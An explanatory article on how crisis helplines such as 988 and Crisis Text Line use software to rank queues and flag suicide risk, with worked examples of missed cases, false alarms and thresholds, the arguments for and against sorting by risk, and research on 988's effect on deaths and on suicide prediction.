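# AI triage on crisis helplines: missed cases, false alarms and counsellor oversight

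## How crisis lines work and where software can flag risk

A crisis line, or helpline, offers immediate support by phone, text or chat to people in distress, including people in suicidal crisis. Crisis lines emerged in the 1950s, as home telephones spread in richer countries. The World Health Organization estimated in its 2018 guide to setting up a crisis line, *Preventing suicide*, that more than 1,000 existed. Most are free and confidential and do not require a name. On some lines, workers mainly listen and let callers work out for themselves what to do. On others, particularly those that focus on suicide prevention, workers ask direct questions about risk and steer the conversation towards some action.

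At busy times, more people contact a crisis line than its workers can answer, so some have to wait. Triage means deciding whom to help first, or what kind of help to give, by how urgent the need seems. Software can attempt part of this by reading what a person types, or a transcript of what they say, and scoring how likely serious risk is. A high score can move the person up the queue or raise a risk flag, which is a mark on the conversation that a worker sees. People disagree about whether lines should use such software, including how accurate it is, how serious its mistakes are, whether staff would catch them, who may use the conversations to build it, and who is responsible for a failure. Most of these disagreements depend on everyday details of how a line runs.

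### One text conversation, from first message to close

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the national crisis line in the United States. Since July 2022, people have been able to reach one of its more than 200 independently run centres by calling or texting 988 or opening a chat on its website. A federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), oversees the network, and a nonprofit administers it. Crisis Text Line is a separate American nonprofit that works by text, web chat and WhatsApp.

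When someone texts 988, an automatic reply offers a choice of services, such as the veterans' line, Spanish or the main line. According to the 988 Lifeline guide for texters, the person then texts back a word to accept the terms of service, answers a brief survey, and gets a "wait" message with some optional questions. The survey for web chat asks, among other things, whether the person is having thoughts of suicide, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The line may therefore hold a typed statement about suicide before anyone there has read anything. Crisis Text Line asks for less at this stage. According to its page *Reach a Volunteer Crisis Counselor*, it sends two automatic messages, one of which asks what is on the person's mind.

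988 then uses the phone's area code to place the text in a shared portal, where any free counsellor in the area code's state can answer it. If nobody picks it up within five minutes, it passes to a national backup pool. The counsellor is the trained volunteer or paid worker who talks with the help-seeker, the person who made contact.

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever it seems to be about. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) divides the conversation into three phases. The counsellor first makes a connection and checks immediate safety, then listens, fills in missing information and works out a safety plan, and finally wraps up and offers follow-up. The safety plan records what the person will do, and whom they will turn to, if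 suicidal thoughts get worse. During the conversation, the counsellor tries to learn whether the person wants to die (desire), means to act (intent) and is able to (capability), and what holds them back ("buffers").

A supervisor, a senior worker and often a clinician, may be watching and advising counsellors during the shift. SAMHSA's *Saving Lives in America* (2024), the federal quality plan for 988, requires text and chat centres to give supervisors a live view of conversations and a way to message the counsellor. Supervisors matter most when a conversation points to imminent risk, a judgement that the person is likely to attempt suicide very soon unless something changes. At Crisis Text Line, the counsellor and supervisor make that judgement together and first try to agree a safety plan with the texter. If the texter cannot plan for their own safety, the supervisor may contact emergency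 services, according to the line's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Sending police, an ambulance or another emergency service without the help-seeker's consent is called an involuntary emergency intervention, which Crisis Text Line describes as rare. WHO notes that some lines elsewhere never intervene, either on principle or because their region has no emergency service to send.

Most conversations end when the counsellor and the person in crisis agree that the immediate crisis has passed. A Crisis Text Line conversation usually lasts 15 to 45 minutes and is followed by an optional survey. A 988 centre may also contact the person again later. 988 Lifeline had recommended follow-up to its centres since 2012, then required it for people with current suicidal thoughts (988 Lifeline, 2023). The 988 counsellor also fills in a record of the conversation, including an assessment of the person's risk.

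### Who answers

Crisis lines use trained volunteers, paid workers without a professional licence, mental health professionals, or some mixture. Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, surveyed the leaders of 159 of the 988 network's 206 centres in mid-2025. Of these, 74% had only paid counsellors, 25% had both paid staff and volunteers, and one centre ran entirely on volunteers. The median centre had 20 counsellors, and only half of the centres answered texts or chats. Most also answered other phone lines, often with the same counsellors on the same shift.

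Crisis Text Line relies on volunteers. They pass a background check and a training course, then commit to four hours a week until they reach 200 hours. The organisation tells texters that the person replying is not a professional. Its supervisors are paid staff with a master's degree in a relevant field or comparable crisis experience. The Veterans Crisis Line instead uses responders employed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the line.

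New 988 counsellors must take a set of core courses, do at least eight live role-plays with a trainer or supervisor and two simulated conversations, and spend 10 to 20 hours observing an experienced colleague. Those who take texts or chats also complete a module on written conversations every year. In February 2026 SAMHSA proposed ten national standards for crisis workers on 988 and other behavioural health lines, including standards for qualifications and supervision, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Model Standards for Crisis Care Workers* (2026).

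The number of hours counsellors work each week may matter more than whether they are paid. Matthews and colleagues cite a study across several centres in which volunteers, who worked far fewer hours a week than paid staff, were less likely to work collaboratively with callers at imminent risk and more likely to send emergency services without consent. In both groups, counsellors who worked more hours a week had better results. This is a correlation, and people who take on more hours may differ in other ways. Still, counsellors who work only four hours a week would presumably benefit most from a good software prompt, though they may also be the least ready to overrule a bad one.

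### Demand and waiting

GAO counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to 988 centres from July 2022 to September 2025, of which 68% were calls. Texts grew fastest, from about 33,000 a month to about 120,000, while calls rose from about 246,000 to 460,000 and chats from about 75,000 to 93,000. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, put total volume in March 2026 at 15% above the year before. Among centre leaders who told Matthews and colleagues their ideal staffing level, 71% had fewer staff than that.

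Waiting times vary much more for chats and texts than for calls. Across those 39 months, the average wait for a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. The monthly average ranged from 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes for chats, and from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts. The answer rate for calls rose from about 83% to 90%, while the rate for texts ranged from 82% to 100% and the rate for chats from 70% to 99%. In one month, the average wait for a text in the backup pool, which takes contacts that local centres cannot, was more than 21 minutes.

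These averages slightly understate how long people wait. SAMHSA measures the wait from when the person finishes the survey, and the average includes only contacts that a counsellor eventually answered. Someone who gives up after ten minutes lowers the answer rate but doesn't affect the average wait.

Texts are slow to be answered largely because each conversation takes so long. In September 2025 the average call lasted 14 minutes, the average chat 30 and the average text conversation 53, with long gaps between replies. A counsellor who took one conversation at a time could get through about four calls an hour, but barely one text. Some counsellors reduce the delay by handling several texts at once, but not every state staffs text and chat around the clock, which adds to it. Surges in demand also affect these channels most. Officials told GAO that the long text waits of June and July 2024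 followed a jump in volume, which they attributed mainly to advertising and to improvements in the text and chat system.

Long text queues reflect staffing and organisation rather than texting itself. The Veterans Crisis Line answered texts in 27.1 seconds on average in fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). 988 could not simply copy it, because the Veterans Crisis Line is a single organisation with its own paid workforce of over 1,100.

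Triage software can change who waits in a queue, but it can't shorten the queue. If callers wait about 35 seconds, moving one of them to the front typically saves that person about half a minute. If texters wait 12 minutes, it could save most of the 12. Software also has more to score in a text queue, because texters have often written a message and answered a survey, while a caller on hold has provided almost no information. Ranking therefore matters mainly for text and chat, and mainly in months when waits are long. Some phone queues are exceptions, such as the 988 backup centres, where calls waited between about one and a half and two and a half minutes on average. The slower channels also tend to serve people in greater need. According to WHO, people who text or chat are younger than callers and at higher risk of suicide on average.

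### Four uses of software

Software can flag risk earliest when it ranks the queue. The ranking is based only on an opening message and perhaps some survey answers, and it determines how soon a counsellor responds. Crisis Text Line orders its queue by estimated risk, whereas SAMHSA bars state-run 988 phone platforms from using call triage systems. If the risk score is too low, a person at serious risk waits unnoticed behind others.

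Software can also alert a counsellor or supervisor during the conversation. By then it has far more to analyse, and it can work on phone calls too because it does not need a queue. However, a trained person is already present, and at 988 that person has to ask about suicide anyway. The alert therefore helps only when the counsellor has overlooked or misjudged a sign, or when a supervisor with many conversations open needs to know which to look at. A wrong score does less direct damage here because the counsellor still exercises their own judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or lack of output over one's own judgement, can weaken this safeguard. A counsellor used to alerts may take the absence of one as reassurance.

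Software can also help review conversations after they end. SAMHSA requires 988 centres to check between 0.5% and 3% of their conversations each month. At September 2025 volume, that would be roughly 3,400 to 20,000 of about 673,000 conversations. Software could read all of them and pick out those a human reviewer should see, either because a counsellor never asked about suicide or because a help-seeker should get a follow-up call. This happens too late to change the conversation, but a reviewer has time to check the software's score before anyone acts on it.

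The most contested use is to have an AI system respond to the person first, asking the opening questions or chatting with them until a counsellor is free. Lines already send automatic greetings, but those are fixed messages. This is the only one of the four uses in which the software communicates directly with someone in distress. SAMHSA requires trained, live counsellors to answer 988 contacts, so an AI system could not take the counsellor's place there.

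### How to count the errors

Software of this kind makes two sorts of mistake. It can leave a person at serious risk unflagged, which is a missed case (a false negative), or it can flag a person who is not at serious risk, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Take 100 invented conversations, with figures chosen only to keep the sums easy:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
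| At serious risk | 8 | 2 (missed cases) | 10 |
| Not at serious risk | 18 (false alarms) | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of help-seekers who are truly at risk, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the software flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, also 80%.

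A counsellor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are truly at risk. Here it is 8 of 26, or about 31%, so software that is "80% accurate" by both earlier measures is still wrong in more than two of every three flags. This happens because people not at risk outnumber those at risk nine to one, and a 20% error rate among 90 people produces more flags (18) than an 80% hit rate among 10 (8). The share of correct flags falls further as serious risk becomes rarer.

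The threshold is the score above which the software raises a flag, and the people who run the line can change it. If they lower it so that the software flags 9 of the 10 people at risk but also 36 of the other 90, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity drops to 60%, and only one flag in five is correct. If they raise it so that the software flags 5 of the 10 and 5 of the 90, half the flags are correct, but the software misses half the people at risk. With the same software, reducing missed cases generally increases false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A pure ranking needs no threshold, because it uses the order of the scores. In a ranked queue, a missed case is someone at serious risk whom the software has placed too far back.

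The table also depends on knowing which ten people were truly at risk. In practice, developers use a reference label, which is the human judgement or recorded outcome against which they score the software as right or wrong. The label might be the risk assessment in the counsellor's record, or a later suicide attempt recorded in hospital data. Counsellors can misjudge risk, and outcomes are hard to trace because, as WHO points out, most contacts are anonymous, brief and never repeated.

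## The case for answering the people at highest risk first

When one counsellor comes free and ten people are waiting, most crisis lines answer whoever wrote first. People who favour ranking by risk argue that using order of arrival is also a choice, and a poor one, because when someone texts has little to do with how much danger they are in. A person in the middle of a suicide attempt may not be able to wait twenty minutes, while someone who wants to talk through a bad week usually can, even if the wait is miserable.

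Supporters of this approach often compare a crisis line to a hospital emergency room. Nancy Lublin, who founded Crisis Text Line, made the comparison in an interview for the Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling* (2019). A hospital treats a patient with a heart attack at once, while a child with a sprained ankle might wait an hour, and Lublin thought a hotline should work the same way. The comparison is persuasive because hardly anyone objects when a hospital does this. Most people in the waiting room would accept the rule in advance, even though it sometimes makes them wait longer, because any of them might have the heart attack next time.

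The technology scholar danah boyd (2022) made the ethical argument more directly in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. As a founding member of the line's board, boyd was defending its record during a controversy over data it had shared with a company, Loris.ai. It is hard to call answering texters in order of arrival ethical, boyd wrote, when some of those waiting may be in the middle of a suicide attempt, even if some people might consider it fair. The line therefore had a duty, boyd argued, to keep improving how it ranked texters, even though this meant using one texter's words to help another without direct consent.

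Answering people in order of arrival looks even worse when many never get an answer. In 2020 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which later became 988, responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023). When a line is that overloaded, a person's place in the queue can determine whether they reach a counsellor at all. High-risk contacts also tend to come at busy times. Crisis Text Line has reported that texters at imminent risk are most numerous between midnight and 4 a.m., which falls within its busy late-night period.

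The hospital comparison is imperfect because a triage nurse can examine the patient, while a text line has only a few typed sentences. The argument holds only if software can use those sentences to identify people in danger at least somewhat better than chance.

### How Crisis Text Line's ranking developed

*Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* (Wallace, 2016) reports that when Crisis Text Line started in 2013, counsellors had to read all the waiting messages and make a gut decision about who needed help most. However, *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (Crisis Text Line, 2017) dates the line's first automatic flags to the launch. Both accounts may be right, since the flags highlighted messages in a queue that counsellors could presumably still see.

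The automatic flags relied on a list of 50 words that staff had chosen mainly by instinct. A program searched each texter's opening messages for these words. A single match marked the conversation as imminent risk, highlighted it in orange and moved it to the top of the queue. Staff called the system Code Orange. It was not trained on past conversations, so it had no reference label. Lublin recalled that high-risk texters reached a counsellor in under two minutes. But the program also flagged people who mentioned suicide only to deny thinking about it, and it missed people who described real danger in words not on the list.

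Staff then tried several standard classifiers, but most ready-made tools were designed for formal writing rather than text messages. They built their own system around pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. They used it to measure the association between words or short phrases in a texter's first few messages (the first three, according to Caring's *A text for help*, an interview with the line's staff from about 2017) and the reference label, which showed whether the counsellor had classified the texter as high-risk. The labels came from a survey that counsellors filled in after each conversation.

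Suppose counsellors rated 100 of 1,000 past conversations as high-risk, and a certain phrase appears in 50 of the 1,000. If the phrase had no connection with risk, about 10% of those 50 conversations, or 5, would be high-risk. Suppose the real number is 20. The phrase then occurs in high-risk conversations four times as often as chance predicts, and PMI is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI = log₂(20 ÷ 5) = log₂(4) = 2

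The phrase also appears in 30 conversations that were not high-risk, fewer than the 45 expected by chance. Its PMI with that outcome is log₂(30 ÷ 45), or about −0.6, where zero would mean no association. The phrase is more strongly associated with high risk than with its absence, so it counts towards a flag.

Because this method scores phrases as well as single words, it can score a denial differently from the alarming word inside it, which is probably how it removed some of the false alarms. It is less reliable for rare phrases. If a phrase had appeared only once, in a high-risk conversation, the number expected by chance would be 0.1, and the resulting ratio of 10 would rank it above the phrase in the example because of one person's message. Such flukes are easier to filter out with a large archive, and Lublin said the line added machine learning once it had about 20 million messages.

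Counsellors also stopped choosing whom to answer. By April 2016, Wallace reported, the line was using an algorithm built from past messages, and counsellors no longer saw the queue. They clicked a button that connected them to the texter whose message ranked as most urgent. Average waits fell by roughly 30% because nobody had to read through the queue before starting a conversation. A line that already answers in order of arrival could not expect the same saving, because its counsellors don't spend time choosing.

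After December 2017, Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* described a newer system that combined the predictions of several deep neural networks. Such networks can take account of how the words in a sentence affect one another, instead of scoring each phrase separately. The system still used only the opening messages and still moved flagged texters to the top of the queue. Unlike the earlier system, it was trained to identify all conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide" in the survey afterwards. That is a much broader group than people at imminent risk, since someone can talk about suicidal thoughts without being likely to act on them soon.

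The organisation illustrated the system with a case from 1 December 2017, when a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters. One person's opening message described an attempt already under way. The software moved the message to the front of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour. Supporters of ranking have cases like this in mind, though a single case can't show how often they happen.

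### What the published figures measure

Crisis Text Line tested the PMI version on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported 90.2% accuracy. Compared with the word list, it produced 52% fewer false alarms and had a 13% lower miss rate.

Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the software sorts correctly, whether it flags them or not. When few people are at serious risk, the figure mostly reflects how the software handles everyone else. In *The Opportunities and Challenges of the First Three Years of Open Up*, Yip, Chan and colleagues (2021) reported on a text and chat service for young people in Hong Kong, where 3.6% of 81,654 sessions fell into the two highest risk levels. Software that never flagged anyone there would be 96.4% accurate but would miss every one of those high-risk sessions.

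Systems with the same accuracy can also differ widely in how many people at risk they miss. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 50 of them with people at serious risk, a system with 90.2% accuracy makes 98 errors. If 5 of those errors are missed cases and 93 are false alarms, the system finds 45 of the 50 people. Another system with the same accuracy could miss all 50 and raise 48 false alarms.

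The comparison with the word list is more useful, but Crisis Text Line did not publish the word list's miss rate alongside it. A 13% reduction in missed cases could mean a drop from 10 missed people in every 100 at risk to about 9, or from 60 to about 52. Either way, the new version seems to have improved more on false alarms than on missed cases.

The organisation reported that the neural networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* (2022) gives the same percentage. This figure measures sensitivity, which is closer to what a crisis line needs to know, but neither account gives a false alarm rate. Without one, the figure is hard to interpret, because software that flagged every texter would have 100% sensitivity. Wallace's earlier figures do suggest that the flags were informative. Conversations that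 followed flagged messages were six times more likely than others to include thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and nine times more likely to end with the counsellor contacting emergency services.

Supporters care most about waiting times, and the reported ones are short. In the two days after the 2016 presidential election, high-risk texters to Crisis Text Line waited 39 seconds on average, although the organisation has put that surge at four times normal volume in one account and eight times in another. By 2019 Lublin gave an average of under 38 seconds. The organisation's *Data Philosophy*, a page from the same year, reported that during five surges 93% of high-risk texters got an answer in under five minutes. "High-risk" here probably means flagged by the software, in which case these figures leave out anyone it missed. All the figures are the organisation's own, and none comes with an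 estimate of how long the same people would have waited if texters had been answered in order of arrival.

### Ranking today, at Crisis Text Line and elsewhere

Crisis Text Line still appears to rank its queue. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that it may use automated processes to set the order in which texters reach a counsellor, based on urgency. An article about the helpline in the first issue of Interconnected, from about 2025, describes AI that moves messages suggesting suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top of the queue. Neither source gives an error rate.

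The line has also added software that works later in the conversation. *Scaling Human Connection with Real-Time AI Conversation Monitoring*, a Databricks conference listing for a presentation by the line's lead data scientist, describes large language models that flag risk signals to counsellors and supervisors during live conversations. When the organisation introduced the neural networks, it hoped for something like this and expected machine learning to detect suicide risk five to ten minutes faster than a counsellor could.

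In the United Kingdom, the text line Shout analyses what people write when they first make contact and gives priority to those most at risk of harm. According to Shout's privacy notice (2026), Crisis Text Line supplies the technology. Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service for young people, reported in 2023 that it had used AI to triage texts since 2018 and that high-risk texters reached a volunteer in seconds. Open Up's software instead rates risk throughout the conversation and shows the counsellor a red flag when the risk is high. The counsellor can change the rating. Yip and colleagues do not describe the software ranking the queue.

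The Trevor Project, an American crisis service for LGBTQ young people, has published the most detail about how it designed its ranking. *How The Trevor Project assesses LGBTQ youth suicide risk with TensorFlow* (Lee, Fichter and colleagues, 2020) describes software that read a short intake form. The form asked whether the young person had attempted suicide before, whether they had thoughts of suicide, how upset they were and, in their own words, what was going on. The software then placed them in a priority or standard queue, and counsellors answered the priority queue first. The reference label was the clinical risk assessment that the counsellor recorded after the conversation.

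The team started from ALBERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of web text. They trained it further on anonymised chat transcripts and posts from the charity's forum so that it would fit the way these young people write. They then trained it on the labelled intake forms. The finished model did better than a simpler one that used only the multiple-choice answers.

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold to minimise the time that high-risk young people spent waiting, rather than to maximise accuracy. They simulated the queue using past demand, the number of counsellors and the model's error rates, and tried every possible threshold. A low threshold produces more false alarms, which fill up the priority queue and make everyone in it wait longer.

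The invented figures from the earlier discussion of thresholds show the effect. Suppose 100 people are waiting, 10 of them at serious risk, and counsellors answer one person a minute. They answer flagged people first, and the order within the flagged and unflagged groups is unrelated to risk.

| Rule | People flagged | At-risk people flagged | Average wait of the 10 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | none | none | 50.5 minutes |
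| High threshold | 10 | 5 | 30.5 minutes |
| Middle threshold | 26 | 8 | 23.5 minutes |
| Low threshold | 45 | 9 | 28 minutes |

The middle threshold works best on this measure, even though the low one catches more of the people at risk. Every threshold beats answering people in order of arrival, even the high one, which misses half of the people at risk. This is probably the best reply to anyone who would reject ranking because the software makes mistakes, although the at-risk people it misses wait longer than they would without ranking.

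### What supporters concede

Ranking a queue doesn't add counsellors, and in the invented queue the average wait across all 100 people is 50.5 minutes under every rule. boyd wrote that the best policy would be to serve everyone immediately, and treated ranking as what a helpline should do when it can't. Shout ranks its queue and aims to respond within five minutes, but warns that waits may be longer at busy times.

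Supporters also admit that opening messages are an unreliable guide to risk. boyd acknowledged that the patterns in them are not always predictable and the signals can be biased. Lee and colleagues found that young people could give very similar answers on the intake form and then receive opposite risk ratings from counsellors after a full conversation. No model can reliably separate people whose answers are nearly the same, so the team suggested that better intake questions might help. To check for bias, they compared error rates across more than 20 demographic categories and reported that the model did not favour or disfavour any group more often than the previous system had.

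Getting more people to answer is a separate task. Crisis Text Line has used another algorithm to detect surges in demand early so it can bring in volunteers sooner. Even so, it has little volunteer time to spare. According to its *Annual Trends*, people contacted the line more than 1.5 million times in 2025, a record, and volunteers gave over 700,000 hours. That is about 28 minutes per contact, and a conversation usually takes 15 to 45 minutes.

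## The case for answering everyone quickly instead of sorting by risk

Unlike Crisis Text Line, the 988 Lifeline does not let its member centres sort their queues by risk. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* sets out the 2025 rules for centres that want to join the network. A centre that is short of capacity may not "triage based on risk" or cope in any other way that delays immediate support. For phone calls, a centre also may not use an answering service, forward calls to a third party, let untrained staff sort callers, or use an automated attendant that makes callers press a key to reach a person. Callers to 988 do hear a menu offering the veterans' line and Spanish, but the national system plays it before any centre picks up.

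The network as a whole does sort people, in a limited way. SAMHSA's *FY 2026 Cooperative Agreement for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Administrator* includes, among its terms for the nonprofit that runs 988, a "prioritized queue" for people who report suicidal thoughts in the survey before a chat or text. Vibrant Emotional Health (2026) announced that it would continue running the network for five years from 15 May 2026. The ban on individual centres sorting people by their own methods therefore doesn't commit 988 to strict order of arrival.

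The priority queue relies on a person's own answer to a question, so it needs no AI. Any use of AI on 988, including software that scores messages, needs SAMHSA's approval. The terms that require this approval also encourage using AI to review the quality of conversations. The minimum standards contain nothing about AI.

The priority queue may also make less difference than expected. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Crisis Chat Interventions*, Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys from about 13,000 chats on the line that became 988. Almost 84% of the people had reported current or recent suicidal thoughts before the chat began. If the figure is still close to that, most chatters would qualify for priority, and the queue would mainly make the minority who answered no wait longer.

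### What an opening message leaves out

The minimum standards give no reasons for the ban on triage. The usual argument against ranking is that risk can change quickly. Someone might write that they can't sleep after an argument, get a low score, and then become much more desperate during a fifteen-minute wait. Software that scores only the opening messages won't detect the change. Rescoring could detect it if the person wrote more, but many people write nothing while they wait for a reply.

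People may also hold back the most serious thing until they trust the person they are talking to. 988 requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, which would be largely unnecessary if everyone at risk raised it unprompted. One reason may be fear. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* mentions a recent survey in which many respondents worried that contacting 988 could lead to forced hospitalisation. Someone with that worry might keep their first message vague, and a helpline that sorts by risk could then place them lower in the queue.

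Ranking people by risk may still be better than answering them in order of arrival, since even a weak signal can bring the average person at risk to a counsellor sooner. The objection is that ranking takes time from the people who find it hardest to say what is wrong. Someone who hides their suicidal thoughts would have an average wait in an unranked queue and a longer one in a ranked queue. Supporters of ranking can accept this and still think ranking is worthwhile, but they need to know how many such people there are.

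### Shortening the wait for everyone

A crisis line that answers within seconds has little need to decide who goes first, which is the practical argument for spending on counsellors. GAO interviewed officials from nine states and two territories about 988 services, and all of them called sufficient staffing and funding key to answering on time. When counsellors are busy almost all the time, a small increase in their number usually cuts waits by a much larger percentage.

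The capacity of local text services varies widely between states. In September 2025, the centres in the median state answered texts in 28 seconds on average, so ranking texts by risk could save almost no time there. But the median state's centres answered only about 60% of the texts they received, and the share ranged from about 6% to about 95% across states. The 28-second average leaves out everyone whose text went unanswered locally, including people passed to the national backup pool. Local capacity has grown quickly. State centres answered about 5% of all 988 texts in July 2022 and about 43% in September 2025, as the number of states with a local text service rose from 18 to 44.

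SAMHSA's 2026 terms mostly follow this approach. The administrator must reach a response rate of at least 90% on every 988 service, including the backup network. It must also run an operations centre that forecasts demand and raises automatic alerts when capacity runs low. Since December 2023 the network has had a dashboard that compares each centre's staffing with its expected calls, and officials in one state told GAO they used it to schedule more staff for busy periods. Such software shortens waits without judging anyone's risk. If its forecast is wrong, the whole queue slows down, but no caller is moved behind another.

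However, hiring is slow and funding is uncertain. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories GAO examined described trouble recruiting or keeping staff, citing reasons that included stressful work, round-the-clock hours and uncompetitive pay. In one state, officials said that losing federal funding would force their centre to cut its hours and phase out texts and chats. KFF counts only 12 states with a dedicated phone fee for 988, often less than 45 cents a month per line, and cites a survey in which 89% of centre leaders had some difficulty finding the resources to hire. A helpline in this position may agree that everyone should get a quick answer and still have to keep people waiting.

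In principle, a helpline can combine fast answers with sorting by risk if it hires as many counsellors as it can afford and ranks people only when a queue forms. Opponents may worry that ranking makes a long queue easier to tolerate. Crisis Text Line's best-known waiting times are for high-risk texters, and a funder who saw only those might conclude that the line had enough staff. Publishing waiting times for everyone else, including people who gave up waiting, would largely address this.

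### Whether 988 has reduced deaths

Answering more people is only worth the money if talking to a counsellor helps. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review of services that people can use without a referral, covers nine studies of phone lines in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call. Several measured distress before and after the same conversation, which can overstate the benefit because people tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway.

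Patel, Liu and Jena (2026) studied suicide deaths instead, in a research letter in the medical journal JAMA. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes their method. The researchers used US death records from January 1999 to December 2024 and fitted a model to the period before July 2022, when 988 replaced a ten-digit number. The model forecasts deaths from recent values, the longer trend and the time of year. The researchers used it to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if the earlier pattern had continued.

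The projection was 39,901 deaths by the end of 2024 (95% confidence interval 38,924 to 40,878). The actual number was 35,529, or 4,372 (11.0%) fewer. The death rate also fell, so the difference is not only due to a pessimistic forecast. According to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), the rate rose from about 11 per 100,000 people in this age group in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then dropped to about 15.

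Patel and colleagues ran several checks to see whether something other than 988 might explain the gap:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten states where answered calls rose most (146.2%) | 18.2% fewer suicide deaths than projected |
| Ten states where answered calls rose least (23.6%) | 10.6% fewer |
| Adults aged 65 and over, who use 988 less | 4.5% fewer |
| Cancer deaths, which 988 should not affect | No significant change |
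| Young people in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines | No similar fall in suicide deaths |

The result also held with the pandemic years left out of the period used to fit the model. That makes it less likely that deaths were simply returning to normal after an unusual few years.

Still, the study can't establish that 988 caused the fall, as the researchers acknowledge. Every state had 988, so they compared the outcome with a forecast rather than with a similar place that lacked the line. Other services also grew at the same time. In a survey of state agencies cited by KFF, the work of mobile crisis teams, which visit people in person, increased by 40% from 2022, and the use of crisis stabilisation centres more than doubled. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that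 states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally.

Deaths fell more in the states where answered calls rose more, which suggests that answering more calls may have helped, but other causes may have contributed too. Answered calls rose about six times as much in the first group of states as in the second, yet the fall in deaths was less than twice as large. A straight line through the two results implies a fall of about 9% in a state where answered calls had not risen at all. This estimate is crude, since it uses only two points and ignores texts and chats, but it is what we would expect if much of the decline came from something that affected every state.

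The choice of age group also calls for some caution. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the team first analysed all ages together, and that the clear decline appeared once they separated the groups. Young people use 988 more, which was a good reason to study them, but a pattern that researchers find after dividing the data is more likely to be partly chance than one they predicted in advance.

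Some supporters go further than the evidence. *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), from PolicyLab, a research centre at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, acknowledges that the data don't show causality, yet treats it as settled that 988 works. A more modest reading is that 988 probably prevented some deaths, though nobody knows how many. The launch also combined an easier number with more than $1.5 billion for capacity and staff, so the study can't separate the benefit of quick answers from that of more people knowing whom to call. The study also didn't compare ranked queues with unranked ones, so it supports expanding a crisis line but doesn't show whom the line should answer first when it is full.

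### What research on predicting suicide found

Decades of attempts to predict suicide have gone badly, which gives clinicians a separate reason to distrust sorting by risk. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Each study measured a possible risk factor, such as a diagnosis or an earlier suicide attempt, and then followed people to see who later had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or died by suicide.

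The researchers summarised the results using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a risk factor ranks a randomly chosen person who later died by suicide above a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Across the three outcomes, the average scores were between 0.56 and 0.58 and had not improved over the 50 years. A queue ordered by predictors this weak would be only slightly better than a random one.

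Most of those studies tested risk factors one at a time, and Franklin and colleagues suggested that machine learning might do better by combining many. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies with 64 models that combined them, covering some 14 million people in five countries. Most of the models classified people well overall, scoring 0.8 or higher. But in most models that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people marked as high-risk went on to die by suicide.

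The two findings are compatible because death by suicide is rare. In the United States, about 15 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, like the software in the earlier example, would flag 12 of those 15 people but also 19,997 of the others, so only about one flag in 1,700 would be right.

Newer methods have not solved this. *Machine Learning Algorithms and Their Predictive Accuracy for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that used more than 35 million medical records and included almost 250,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms gave a low-risk rating to more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Of those they rated high-risk, about 6% died by suicide and fewer than 20% came back to a health service after harming themselves. Spittal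 and colleagues concluded that these results did not justify changing guidelines that discourage using risk scores to allocate care.

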